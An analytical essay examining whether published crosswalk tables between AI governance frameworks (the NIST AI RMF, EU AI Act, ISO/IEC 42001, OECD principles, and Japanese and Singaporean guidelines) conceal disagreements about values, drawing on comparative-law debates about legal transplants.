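# Do crosswalks between countries' AI rules hide disagreements about values?

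## What is an AI crosswalk, and how could it hide a disagreement?

An AI crosswalk is a table that matches parts of one law, standard or guideline on artificial intelligence with parts of another. Companies and public bodies use these tables to navigate rules that cover similar topics in different words. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists crosswalks on its *Crosswalk Documents* web page, including examples from Japan, Korea, Singapore and Microsoft.

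NIST, a federal agency that writes technical standards and guidance, made one of the earliest crosswalks. Its *Crosswalk* of January 2023, still marked as a draft for comment, compares NIST's AI Risk Management Framework with four other texts. Each row starts with a quality that NIST thinks an AI system should have, followed by the nearest words from the other texts. The fairness row places NIST's "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed" beside "Human-centered values and fairness" for the principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and "Non-discrimination" for the European Union's AI Act, then only a proposal. The row doesn't explain how these phrases match. NIST's framework is the table's anchor document, meaning that it supplies the rows and the other texts appear only where they fit its headings.

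A compliance officer whose company sells hiring software in Ohio and Germany would use this row to find which part of European law to read next. Because the company has already tested its product for bias along NIST's lines, the officer might also be tempted to think that it may already have dealt with that part. A regulator drafting national guidance could use a crosswalk to check the draft for gaps against other countries' texts, or to judge whether a foreign company's paperwork covers roughly the right topics.

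To a diplomat, the row is a sign that governments are converging, or at least a place to start talks. In a joint roadmap of December 2022, the EU–US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) set out to develop "interoperable definitions" of terms such as trustworthy, risk, harm and bias. Governments have kept referring to interoperability since, for instance in the Seoul Declaration that the EU and ten countries signed in May 2024. But Onikepe (2024), in *Interoperability in AI Governance*, found no global agreement on what interoperability between AI governance systems means.

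All these uses depend on the entries in a row matching in the way that matters to the reader. If "fair" and "non-discrimination" are based on different ideas of what people are owed, the compliance officer may stop work too early and the diplomat may report an agreement that does not exist.

### The frameworks that recur

A few texts often appear in crosswalks. We call them all "frameworks" for convenience, although only one is a law.

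The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024, binds the companies that supply AI systems in the EU and the organisations that use them. It mainly governs products, and the duties depend on what a system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sorts systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next level covers high-risk uses such as CV-sorting software and credit scoring, which must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, human oversight and accuracy. The Act covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter.

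The whole Act was due to apply by August 2027, but the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national authorities were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, therefore postponed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm White & Case's alert *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The dates below come from the regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which agree.

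| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; EU and national governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; end of the grace period for older systems to mark synthetic content |
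| 2 August 2027 | At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing scheme) in each member state |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers (Annex I) |

Much of what crosswalks map therefore does not apply yet. For example, the tables in the OECD's due diligence guidance for companies cite the AI Act's articles on risk management and quality management, neither of which applies before December 2027. A row can correctly describe the text of a duty that no one has to meet yet.

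The NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) dates from January 2023. NIST (2023) describes it as voluntary, "rights-preserving" and suitable for organisations of any size in any sector. It governs the process by which an organisation handles the risks of its AI systems, and divides that process into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is prepared to bear. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the chapter from which the fairness row takes its heading, NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment and notes that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures. NIST is now revising the framework.

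The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, which write standards for industry worldwide, published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. Following it is voluntary, but an organisation can pay an accredited auditor to certify that it does. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), the standard covers an organisation's management system, including its policies, roles, risk assessments and efforts at improvement, and has thirty-eight controls under nine objectives. A certificate usually lasts three years, with an audit every year. The standard does not define which risks are unacceptable. That definition has to come from the context, a contract or the law, so a company could in principle hold a certificate and still sell something that the AI Act bans.

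The OECD AI Principles, which OECD member countries adopted as a Recommendation in 2019, are the most general of the five. They are not binding, and Holistic AI (2024), a company that sells AI compliance software, classes both them and the AI RMF as not compulsory. They do not fit neatly into the categories of product, process or organisation. They set aims for governments and for anyone who develops or runs an AI system (that AI be human-centred, fair, transparent, robust and accountable), but do not specify how to meet them.

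Japan's AI Guidelines for Business are also voluntary. The country's economy ministry and its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued them in April 2024, merging three older sets of guidelines, and published version 1.2 in March 2026. The OECD's tables still refer to version 1.1. The ministries call the Guidelines "non-binding soft law" and divide their audience of organisations, including public bodies, into those that develop AI, provide it or use it in their business. One reason they give for avoiding legislation is that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. They also warn that too many precautions could reduce the benefits of AI.

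### Wording, legal technique and value

Texts with such different authors and purposes will differ at almost every point, and most of the differences are harmless. Some are only in wording. The OECD reports that the AI Act and the AI RMF both adopt its definition of an AI system, refer to it, or depart from it only slightly. A crosswalk row that matches those definitions loses very little.

Other differences are in legal technique: who has to act, when, what records they must keep, who checks, and what happens if they fail. A statute enforced with fines and a standard checked by a paid auditor may both aim to get AI systems well documented. Technique matters a good deal to a company's lawyers, but two legislatures can choose different techniques while wanting the same thing.

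A value disagreement is a disagreement about what should be protected, or how much it should count against other things. One rule might forbid a use of AI because it offends human dignity, while another might allow the same use if the benefits were large enough. Redrafting the rules can't remove this disagreement, because the people behind them want different outcomes.

Technique and value are not always easy to separate. Japan's choice of soft law is a choice of technique, but the ministries made it partly because they did not want to lose the benefits of innovation, which is a judgement about what matters. The safest way to separate the two is to look at the conduct each rule permits and the reason for permitting it, rather than at the form of the rule. Dhiman argues that existing crosswalks flatten differences in legal status, in what each framework governs and in how each conceives of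 risk, and that no mapping can remove these differences. That seems right, but the first two are differences of technique and the third may or may not involve values, so a crosswalk can be badly incomplete without hiding any moral disagreement.

### A test for hidden disagreement

A row in a crosswalk hides a value disagreement if all of the following hold:

1. Some realistic system satisfies one entry in the row and breaches the other.
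2. The reason lies in what each rule protects or how much weight it gives to it.
3. The table does not say so.

For a voluntary framework, "breach" can only mean not doing what the text recommends. The system has to be realistic because a clever lawyer can invent a case where almost any two rules give different results, and a crosswalk row that misleads only about imaginary products does little harm.

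Emotion recognition at work is an example that passes. Suppose a crosswalk places the AI Act's list of banned practices beside the AI RMF step where an organisation decides whether to deploy a system. This pairing is invented but natural, since both entries bear on whether to deploy at all. Now suppose a call centre wants software that infers from employees' voices when they are frustrated, so that a supervisor can step in. The company consults its staff, tests the software across accents and age groups, restricts who can see the scores, and concludes that the gains outweigh the risks. Where no statute forbids the software, the company has done what the AI RMF recommends. NIST says the decision to deploy should rest on the system's trustworthiness and on "the relative risks, impacts, costs, and benefits".

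In the EU the same software is illegal except for medical and safety purposes, however carefully a company weighs its use. The European Parliament and Council describe the banned practices as contradicting Union values and violating fundamental rights. If the table puts the two entries side by side without comment, the row hides a disagreement about values.

Organisations following the AI RMF are also supposed to understand and manage their legal duties, so a company in Europe would find out about the ban, but only as a fact about local law. The same company could go on using the software in another country while still following the AI RMF.

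Microsoft's crosswalk, hosted by NIST, maps the AI RMF to a final draft of ISO/IEC 42001. One of its rows fails the test for a hidden disagreement about values. It matches an AI RMF item that recommends monitoring a system's behavior in production with ISO clauses that include one on recording event logs. A bank's staff might review a sample of a credit-scoring system's decisions every week but keep no automatic log. The bank would then satisfy the AI RMF item but not the ISO clause. Yet both are meant to catch problems in a live system, and both give the same weight to the interests of the bank's customers. The AI Act also legally requires record-keeping for high-risk systems, and public authorities can enforce this with fines. The bank could therefore be fined heavily for treating the entries as interchangeable, even though they reflect no disagreement about what deserves protection.

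### What the publishers claim and what readers infer

If a crosswalk row links two items without noting any differences between them, the harm depends on how people interpret the link. Publishers of crosswalks generally claim only that the items are related, which is much weaker than claiming that meeting one meets the other. NIST calls its January 2023 table "an illustration" of how the texts relate. On its list of crosswalks, NIST warns that listing a table is not an endorsement of the other document, "nor does it imply that either resource comprehensively covers the contents of the other". The OECD says more bluntly that each table in its due diligence guidance "is not an equivalency framework", because the scope and nature of the expectations may vary.

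To get on NIST's list, a table has to describe the AI RMF accurately, map it to a text that is free online, and contain no advertising. NIST does not require the table to describe the other framework accurately.

Readers have reasons to infer more. The OECD offers its tables to help companies apply several countries' frameworks at once, and a company using them this way must eventually decide whether work done for one framework is enough for another. Dhiman finds that the tables circulating among practitioners typically imply that the AI Act, the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 are "largely substitutable once aligned". This is one author's reading of the documents, and Dhiman did not ask compliance staff how they use them, so it is plausible but unmeasured that readers make this inference.

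EU law has its own ways of making compliance with one text count as compliance with another. One is the harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites it, authorities presume that companies following it meet the legal requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, updated in October 2026, reports that the first such standard for the AI Act, on quality management, was published that month and that the rest are still in preparation. The Digital Omnibus adds another route by allowing the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements where EU product law already gives an "equivalent level of protection" of health, safety or fundamental rights. In both cases, the law identifies what has to match and a public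 body makes a decision, whereas nobody makes such a decision about a row in a crosswalk.

A general disclaimer does not meet the demand that the table show where values differ. The compliance officer with the hiring software would know from it that the match may be incomplete, but would still have to find out which rows are affected and whether the missing part is a form to fill in or a different idea of fairness.

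## What do the published crosswalks treat as the same?

The affected rows are easier to find when a crosswalk prints more of each text. Some of the tables on NIST's list give only headings, and others only clause numbers. Of two that NIST produced with Japan, one prints full definitions and the other has a column for differences.

### Five documents in one fairness row

NIST's seven-row table of January 2023 has NIST, OECD and EU columns, plus columns for two other American documents. Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, governs federal agencies' use of AI. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House published in October 2022, is non-binding advice. The entries in the fairness row contain quite different commitments.

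| Document | Entry in the fairness row | What it commits its author to |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | "Fair – with Harmful Bias Managed" | NIST advises organisations to manage bias that does harm, which is less than removing all bias. |
| OECD AI Principles | "Human-centered values and fairness" | Governments endorse an aim, with no way to tell when a system has met it. |
| Proposed EU AI Act | "Non-discrimination" | The European Commission proposes to protect people from discrimination by AI. |
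| Executive Order 13960 | "Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values; Responsible" | The President tells federal agencies to obey existing law and to respect values that the table does not name. |
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | "Algorithmic discrimination protections", "Proactive assessment of equity in design", and phrases on accessibility and basic safeguards | The White House recommends that designers look for unfairness before a system is in use. |

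NIST also puts "Lawful and respectful of our Nation's values" in the order's cell in the privacy row. There it adds a quotation from the order, which tells agencies to keep AI "consistent with all applicable laws", including those on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The crosswalk therefore matches both privacy and fairness to the same general promise to obey the law. A European official trying to find out what the order means by fairness would learn only that it relates to American law and values.

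Suppose a federal agency buys software that picks out benefit claims for fraud checks. The agency's lawyers confirm that it breaks no law, but nobody examines during design whether it will send more honest claimants from one ethnic group to investigators than from another. The agency has met the order's entry, at least as the quotation in the privacy row explains it, but not the Blueprint's. The entries differ partly in technique, because the Blueprint specifies when to check. But the Blueprint also treats an unequal burden as a concern even if no statute forbids it, whereas the order leaves that judgement to existing law. The table includes no comment on this difference, so the row probably hides a disagreement about values, in this case between two American administrations rather than two continents.

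The "probably" is needed because the order's wording is vague. An official who believes the nation's values include equal treatment of claimants would say the agency had failed to follow the order too. A phrase that readers can interpret according to their own values will match almost any entry placed beside it in a crosswalk.

The row's other pairs are harder to test because the entries are so short. The table doesn't include how each side measures bias or what its discrimination law allows, and whether "managed" and "non-discrimination" permit the same hiring software depends on both.

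### Definitions side by side

NIST's *Crosswalk 1*, which Japan's AI Safety Institute submitted to the list in April 2024, compares terms in the AI RMF with terms in Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. It gives both documents' definitions of fairness. NIST's definition "includes concerns for equality and equity" and covers issues such as harmful bias and discrimination. NIST sorts bias into three categories: systemic bias in data, organisations and society; statistical bias from causes such as unrepresentative samples; and bias from the mental shortcuts of the people who build and use the system.

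Japan's definition has no such categories. It tells businesses to try to end prejudice and discrimination based on backgrounds such as race, gender, nationality, age, political opinion and religion. It also says that some biases cannot be avoided, and that businesses should evaluate whether these are "acceptable from the perspective of respecting human rights and diverse cultures".

Both definitions allow some bias to remain, but they differ in how an organisation should judge it. Suppose a hospital wants to use speech-recognition software for appointment calls. The software misunderstands speakers of one regional dialect twice as often as other callers, because few recordings of the dialect exist. The hospital measures the gap, narrows it as far as it can, documents what remains, and decides that shorter waits for everyone outweigh it. This can fairly be called managing a harmful bias. But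 the hospital has not asked whether the remaining gap is compatible with respect for the dialect speakers' rights and culture, which is the question under Japan's definition. If the gap is not compatible, shorter waits for other callers would not obviously make it so.

NIST calls its own framework rights-preserving, so a careful hospital might ask Japan's question anyway. Still, the two definitions point to different standards, and they differ on what counts and how much. The row does not hide this difference, since anyone who reads across it will see that only Japan's definition contains a test of acceptability.

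The table also records that Japan's Guidelines have no definition of validation, explainability, interpretability or privacy, and no clear mention of resilience. In most of these cases it adds what the Guidelines offer instead. For explainability and interpretability, this is advice to work out what kind of explanation people need, partly to give them "a sense of satisfaction and security". NIST defines explainability as a representation of how a system works. If a bank gave rejected loan applicants a short, friendly account that satisfied them but represented the scoring model badly, it would go some way towards the Japanese aim and fall short of NIST's. This may be a disagreement about whether an explanation is meant to inform people or to reassure them, although the Japanese advice also mentions presenting evidence of how the AI operates. Here too, the table shows both texts, so the reader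 can compare them.

The crosswalk less consistently flags terms that Japan defines and NIST does not. In the row on accountability and transparency, Japan's side defines both terms, while NIST's side defines only transparency and leaves accountability blank without comment. But a final row, "Other Terminology", lists four Japanese terms that the AI RMF does not define: human-centric, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The entry for "human-centric" contains the strongest statement on the Japanese side: businesses must at least not violate human rights that the Constitution guarantees or that are internationally recognised, and all the other principles derive from this.

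### "No differences noted"

NIST's *Crosswalk 2*, from September 2024, compares concepts instead of terms, across 39 topics. For each topic, it lists the relevant items of the AI RMF, the sections of the Guidelines that Japan identified as addressing the topic, and observations on similarities and differences. The observation is "No differences noted" for 33 of the topics, including fairness and bias, privacy, safety, human oversight, risk tolerance and societal values.

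A footnote limits the claim. The phrase means that the two sides found no major conceptual differences, and "it does not imply that no differences are present". The other six topics have these observations:

| Topic | Difference recorded |
|---|---|
| Adversarial attacks | NIST adds testing by "red teams", who attack a system to find its weaknesses. |
| AI deployment | Japan suggests incentives for reporting problems after deployment. |
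| Decommissioning | NIST emphasises shutting systems down safely. Japan focuses on informing stakeholders after a service ends. |
| Diversity and interdisciplinarity | NIST adds expertise from several disciplines. |
| Drift (a system's behaviour changing over time) | NIST adds regular monitoring to detect and respond to it. |
| Pre-trained models | NIST lists a wide range of concerns, including privacy and bias, and adds controls on third-party technology. Japan goes into more detail on security. |

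Most of these concern technique. Red teams, monitoring and incentives are ways of finding problems that both sides want to find. Decommissioning comes closest to a question of values. A company that safely shut down a companionship app for elderly people without telling its users would have done what NIST emphasises but neglected what Japan focuses on. People could disagree about whether the company owes users an explanation or only a safe shutdown, but the crosswalk doesn't hide that difference, because this row records it.

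European and American officials had described their own differences in a similar way. The Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) says the two sides may have "different views on regulatory approaches", such as who is responsible for assessing risk, whether the law should require a risk management system, and how to balance regulation with voluntary measures. It presents the values as shared from the start. If officials begin from that assumption, they have little reason to look for differences of value when they fill in a table, and an empty column would show only that nobody looked. This is a guess, since no available record shows how the US–Japan observations were written, but the six recorded differences fit it.

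The two US–Japan tables also treat some of the same topics differently. The first, from April, recorded that Japan's Guidelines did not define privacy, explainability or interpretability and did not clearly mention resilience. The second, from September, noted no differences on "Privacy", "Explainability and Interpretability" or "Secure and Resilient". Both can be correct, because a text can deal with privacy at length without defining it. But a company that read only the second table would not learn of these gaps.

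Fairness is the clearest example of a lost difference. The first table shows the difference over unavoidable bias, but the entry in the second is "No differences noted." All three conditions hold: the hospital with the speech-recognition software satisfies one side and not the other, the reason is the standard for judging the remaining bias, and the second table omits that reason. The row does direct readers to the Japanese fairness principle, but only as one of 28 references to different parts of the Guidelines, and readers who see "No differences noted" have little reason to look them all up.

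The risk-tolerance row has a different problem. It lists seven AI RMF items and a single Japanese reference, to a passage on setting a company's AI governance goals in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.0* (2024). "Degree of risk tolerance" is the last of four things those goals might contain. A company whose AI poses only minor risks need not set any goals, although it is expected to say so and explain why. One of the seven AI RMF items, however, recommends that organisations determine and document their risk tolerances. A small firm that sells a stock-counting app to shops could therefore follow the Japanese text, set no goals, and not do what the American item recommends.

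The table leaves out this difference in what the firm has to do. The difference is still one of technique, because both passages leave the firm's managers to decide how much risk is too much. The row therefore does not meet the test for a hidden disagreement about values, even though "no differences" is a poor description of it.

The row on societal values is less clear. The main Japanese reference is to a goal on "social acceptance", under which companies should find out what stakeholders think of an AI system before serious work begins. In the Ministry's worked example, a company sorts its products by how likely the public is to accept them if the company explains them well. The most relevant American item is a recommendation to document laws, norms and expectations, along with a system's good and bad effects on individuals and communities.

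This crosswalk row makes two frameworks look further apart in their values than they are, which can happen whenever a row matches fragments of longer texts. A supermarket chain might plan to use cameras that recognise known shoplifters, and surveys and interviews with citizens' groups might suggest that most people approve. The chain has then made a serious attempt to understand social acceptance, but it has not recorded what happens to a customer whom the cameras wrongly identify. Public approval and harm to individuals are different concerns, so the row seems to pass the test when read alone. But other parts of the same appendix tell companies to examine risks as well as benefits, so a chain that followed the whole Japanese text would have considered the wrongly identified customer.

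### How the anchor document shapes the result

The 39 topics come from NIST's Playbook, a companion to the AI RMF that suggests ways to carry it out. Japan chose which of its own sections to cite, but only under NIST's headings, so a Japanese concept with no matching heading gets no row.

Japan's Guidelines have ten common principles. The second table cites the sections on the first eight but not those on the last two, fair competition and innovation, which the first table lists as terms that NIST does not define. The second table does include one innovation item for developers, under both "Safety" and "Validity and Reliability", without explanation.

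The human-centric principle, from which Japan says everything else derives, has no topic of its own either. Its section appears under eight topics, from environmental impact to human–AI teaming, but not under safety, although the first table describes "human-centric" as a complement to safety. The only section from the main part of the Guidelines cited under "Secure and Resilient" is the one on education and literacy, while the section on security appears only under "Risky Emergent Behavior". This may be a slip, or Japan may have thought that security depends on trained staff.

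A missing row can matter as much as a misleading one. A developer of medical-imaging AI might refuse to let other firms connect their products to its system because it can't check how they would use the system. The refusal may be sound risk management under the AI RMF. But Japan's tenth principle is that businesses should promote innovation across society and consider interoperability, so under that principle the refusal counts against the developer, though perhaps not decisively. How much caution should give way to the benefits of new products is a question of value. The three-part test can't detect this disagreement because it applies only to rows, and the crosswalk has no row for the tenth principle. A crosswalk could therefore pass the test on every row and still omit the principle on which the two sides differ most.

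Reversing the anchor would show some of this. A table that began with Japan's ten principles would have a row for innovation, and somebody would have to decide what, if anything, to put in NIST's cell. The Korean crosswalk on NIST's list partly does this. NIST (2024) says the table compares the AI RMF with a guidebook by Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association "from two perspectives", and one version starts from the guidebook's 67 verification items. With two anchors, a concept disappears only if it is missing from both sets of headings. Two anchors do not help with a row like the one on fairness, where both sides have the heading but differ over what it means.

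### Clause titles and numbers

NIST's list includes a Microsoft crosswalk between the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001. It quotes the AI RMF items in full but gives only the titles of the ISO clauses, and it has no column for differences. One row matches two ISO clauses on assessing a system's impact on individuals, groups and society with an AI RMF item that recommends evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results.

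An assessment of impact and an assessment of fairness can reach different conclusions. Suppose a lender's credit-scoring system makes some customers pay about two euros a month more than they should. The effect on each person's life is minor, but if nearly all of those customers belong to one ethnic group, an evaluation of fairness would find a serious problem. A lender that looked only at the size of the effects could say that it had assessed the impact on individuals and groups, but it would not have met the AI RMF item. The two assessments differ in whether they consider only how badly people fare or also whether groups fare alike, and the table does not show this difference.

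The row passes the test on the titles alone. Reading the standard could change that verdict, because an assessor may count unequal treatment as an impact in itself, in which case the two entries would require much the same work. The table's format doesn't let a reader tell whether this is so.

Some of the clause titles are also unreliable. The table matches the AI RMF item on documenting risk tolerances with "6.1.1 Objective", but elsewhere calls the same clause "General". It labels clause B.2.2 "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another, and it gives two different titles for B.3.2. These look like copying errors, which can easily go unnoticed because NIST's accuracy requirement covers only the AI RMF.

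Singapore's AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to assess their own AI systems. The October 2023 crosswalk, listed by NIST (2023), places categories of the AI RMF beside AI Verify item numbers, such as "Fairness 7.4.2", but does not include the text of the items. That text is in the *Annex* (2024) published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank that works on data protection.

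The row on workforce diversity looks like a poor match. Under the AI RMF category, organisations should give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks. The Singaporean counterparts include checking data quality, detecting unusual inputs, testing for bias throughout a system's life, and making sure that training data represent the system's users. The items that come closest to addressing the workforce are recommendations for a representative group to label data and for a committee drawn from data science, technology, risk and product teams. Another item is a suggestion to consult affected communities, where feasible, on the right definition of fairness.

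A bank could do all of this, with representative data and a committee spanning four departments, and have a management team of men of the same age and background. It would have done little about workforce diversity as NIST means it, which includes demographics as well as expertise. Whether the gap is one of values depends on why diversity matters. If a diverse team is useful only because it notices more problems, then good data tests serve the same purpose. If people have a claim to take part in decisions about systems that will affect them, representative data can't substitute for their participation. The words "equity" and "inclusion" suggest that NIST has at least some of the second idea in mind, so the row plausibly hides a disagreement about values from a reader who sees only the item numbers.

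The public descriptions of this crosswalk make it sound more complete than it is. MDDI's *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, an announcement by Singapore's digital ministry, describes the interoperability of the two frameworks as "achieved" through the mapping. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework and The U.S* says the table shows how adopting one framework "can be used to meet the criteria of the other". It also explains that the mapping is not one-to-one, and that it leaves out AI Verify's technical tests because the AI RMF has no toolkit to match them with. Those tests include several competing measures of fairness. AI Verify does not set ethical thresholds or give systems a pass or fail, so the company chooses which measure to use and how large a gap to tolerate. The two frameworks match partly because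 the crosswalk leaves out the tests, where that choice would become visible.

### Rows that do not chain

Because the same frameworks recur in several crosswalks, a company might combine them. For example, it might use one table that links NIST to ISO/IEC 42001 and another that links ISO/IEC 42001 to Singapore's AI Verify to map NIST to AI Verify. This would work if the rows expressed equivalence, because when A is equivalent to B and B to C, A is equivalent to C.

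Following two crosswalks in sequence can give a different match from using a direct one. Microsoft's table matches the fairness item in NIST's AI RMF with ISO's clauses on impact assessment. A June 2024 table from the AI Verify Foundation, which oversees AI Verify, matches the ISO section on impact assessment with two safety items and one on inclusive growth and well-being. The safety items cover assessing how much is at stake and assigning someone to review a system after its release. Under the third, developers should aim for good outcomes for people, society and the environment. None of the three involves comparing how different groups fare. However, the direct table between NIST and Singapore lists AI Verify's fairness items beside the AI RMF category that contains the evaluation of fairness.

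So a company that followed published crosswalks from the United States' framework to the ISO standard, and from there to Singapore's framework, would lose fairness along the way. Each link may be a reasonable pointer to related reading. But the hiring-software company in Ohio and Germany cannot use a chain of crosswalks to make a certificate or test report earned under one framework count under another.

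## Can the same rule mean the same thing in two legal systems?

A chain of crosswalks can lose a topic, but even a single row depends on the harder assumption that texts from two legal systems can serve the same function. Comparative lawyers, who study how legal systems differ, have debated this for decades, mostly in relation to contracts and property. Their arguments give reasons to trust some rows more than others.

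### Starting from the problem

The German scholars Konrad Zweigert and Hein Kötz gave the best-known answer in their textbook *An Introduction to Comparative Law*. Legal terms rarely match across countries, so they compare rules by the problem each one solves. In Germany, a promise to make a gift generally binds only if a notary has recorded it. English law has no such requirement, but English courts refuse to enforce a promise unless it is in a deed or the other side gives something in return. Both rules protect people who make promises without seriously meaning them.

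Zweigert and Kötz therefore advised researchers to start from a problem instead of a legal term, search all of the foreign law for whatever deals with it, and compare the practical results. If the results match, the rules are functionally equivalent, however different they look. They also proposed a presumption that developed legal systems solve the same problem with much the same result, so a researcher who finds a large difference should check whether the question was too narrow or the missing rule is in another branch of the law.

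Zweigert and Kötz limited the presumption in a way that matters for AI. They applied it to relatively unpolitical parts of private law, such as the sale of goods, but not to subjects strongly shaped by moral views, such as family law and inheritance.

Anyone who counts work done under one entry of a crosswalk as work done under the other makes the same presumption. Most of the publishers do not claim that it holds, and none of them argue for it or have done the research that could support it. The second US–Japan table, for instance, does not show what would happen to a patient or a job applicant under each text. Discrimination, privacy and acceptable risk also look more like the subjects that Zweigert and Kötz excluded from the presumption than like the sale of goods. Their method would be a good way to fill in a crosswalk, but it does not justify leaving the column for differences empty.

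### Do rules travel, or only words?

Alan Watson, a Scottish legal historian, thought that legal systems resemble each other mainly because lawyers copy. Pierre Legrand recounts one of Watson's examples in *A impossibilidade de “transplantes jurídicos”*, the Portuguese translation of his 1997 article attacking Watson. Rules on married couples' property passed from the Visigoths to the Iberian peninsula, from Spain to California, and from California to other western states. These societies had little else in common, so Watson concluded that a rule needs no close tie to the society that uses it. He even thought that one basic code of private law for the whole Western world would be fairly easy to draft.

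But a former member of the Scottish Law Commission had told Watson that when English and Scottish teams tried to unify their contract law, they found that their apparent common ground rested on opposite habits of thought. Watson thought this too academic. He replied that practising lawyers and businesspeople notice only differences in the rules, often with irritation.

If Watson is right, a crosswalk that accurately quotes both texts captures most of what matters. But his evidence comes largely from the history of private law. In *Legal Irritants*, Teubner (1998) cites William Ewald's research on the American Revolution, which broadly confirmed Watson's account for private law but contradicted it for public law, where politics changed the rules directly. Most AI regulation sets duties that public authorities enforce, so it is closer to public law, where Watson's account did badly.

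Otto Kahn-Freund, a labour lawyer who fled from Germany to Britain, took a position between these extremes. He placed legal rules on a scale from "mechanical" to "organic". A mechanical rule can be moved between legal systems almost as easily as a carburettor from one engine to another. An organic rule depends on its surroundings, above all on who holds political power, and may fail elsewhere. Kahn-Freund used the Industrial Relations Act of 1971, which brought American ideas about collective bargaining to Britain, as a cautionary example. Most large unions refused to register under it, and Parliament repealed it in 1974.

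Kahn-Freund's scale offers a way to sort the rows of a crosswalk. A duty to keep event logs is probably near the mechanical end, since a log records the same events in Japan and the United States. A ban on emotion recognition at work is nearer the organic end, because it settles a conflict between employers and employees. Kahn-Freund would expect rows near the organic end to mislead more often, even if their entries had identical wording.

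Legrand denies that any rule can move from one legal system to another. He argues that a rule consists of words and their meaning, and that the meaning comes partly from interpreters whose schooling, language and history have taught them what to expect from law. When another country adopts the words, its interpreters read them differently. In an English passage that Teubner quotes, Legrand writes that a rule's meaning "does not survive the journey from one legal culture to another". On this view, two columns of a crosswalk that both contain the word "fair" share the word but not its meaning.

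This argument is too broad. If meaning depends on a whole culture, the rows on record-keeping fail along with the rows on fairness, and a compliance officer can't tell which need a lawyer's attention. Teubner adds that Legrand has to explain why Western countries have borrowed many legal institutions quickly and smoothly, and that Legrand's own evidence is modest. Mousourakis (2013), in *Legal Transplants and Legal Development*, accepts that law depends on its surroundings but finds that the claim that transplants are impossible exaggerates cultural differences and contradicts history.

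Watson replied that Legrand's views were old-fashioned, a return to the idea that law is the spirit of a people, and complained of big words without substance. He thought Legrand had neglected legal history, which is full of borrowed law. Yet Watson conceded that a transplanted rule is not the same in its new system. A country borrows the rule, concept or institution, but not the spirit of the system that produced it.

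With this concession, the two men disagree less than their language suggests. Both accept that a rule's words can move from one legal system to another and that their effect changes when they do. They disagree about whether enough remains to call the result the same rule. The concession matters more for crosswalks than this disagreement does, because it shows that even the best-known defender of legal borrowing did not claim that matching words produce matching effects.

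### Good faith in Britain

Teubner, a German scholar of law and society, rejects the image of a transplant because it allows a foreign rule only two outcomes, acceptance or rejection by the host. He calls such a rule an "irritant" instead. Lawyers reinterpret it to fit their own law, and the people and companies it governs react according to their own interests. Those reactions lead to further changes in the law. This usually creates a new difference between the two systems.

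His example is a 1993 EU directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts. Under the directive, a term is unfair if, contrary to "the requirement of good faith", it creates a significant imbalance between the parties at the consumer's expense. Britain copied this test into its regulations in 1994. British contract law had no general principle of good faith, and two years earlier, in Walford v Miles, the House of Lords had called a duty to negotiate in good faith "inherently repugnant to the adversarial position of the parties".

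German judges, by contrast, had applied good faith (*Treu und Glauben*) for most of the century. They used it to add duties to a contract, such as a duty to inform or cooperate with the other side. They also used it to stop people from abusing their rights, and even to rewrite contracts after drastic changes in circumstances. Law professors arranged the decisions into an elaborate system, and the judges followed it.

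Teubner argues that this use of good faith suited the German economy. Banks financed companies for the long term, suppliers cooperated closely, and trade associations coordinated whole industries. Companies that rely on each other's trust need protection against a partner who exploits it. British companies had shorter horizons, competed harder and managed from the top, so the typical danger was a powerful company imposing its will on a weaker party. Teubner therefore predicted that British judges would use good faith to forbid excesses rather than to require cooperation. He also expected them to reason from familiar relationships, such as landlord and tenant or doctor and patient, instead of building a system.

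Standard contracts show how the same test could lead to opposite results. In George Mitchell v Finney Lock Seeds, a 1983 case under an earlier British statute, farmers had paid about £200 for cabbage seed that produced a worthless crop. They lost more than £60,000, but the contract limited their claim to the price of the seed. The whole trade used similar clauses, and Teubner notes that the court counted this against the seller. To British judges, terms that every seller imposes look like a failure of competition. In Germany, where trade associations routinely draft such terms, it made no difference whether an association or a single company had written them.

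Teubner's argument challenges the functional method as well as Watson. Zweigert and Kötz assumed that legal systems face the same problems. If Teubner is right, German and British judges faced different problems, one arising from too much trust and the other from too much power, so the two rules had no common function. A fairness row in a crosswalk could have the same defect if one side's drafters were worried about biased data and the other side's about who gets to make decisions.

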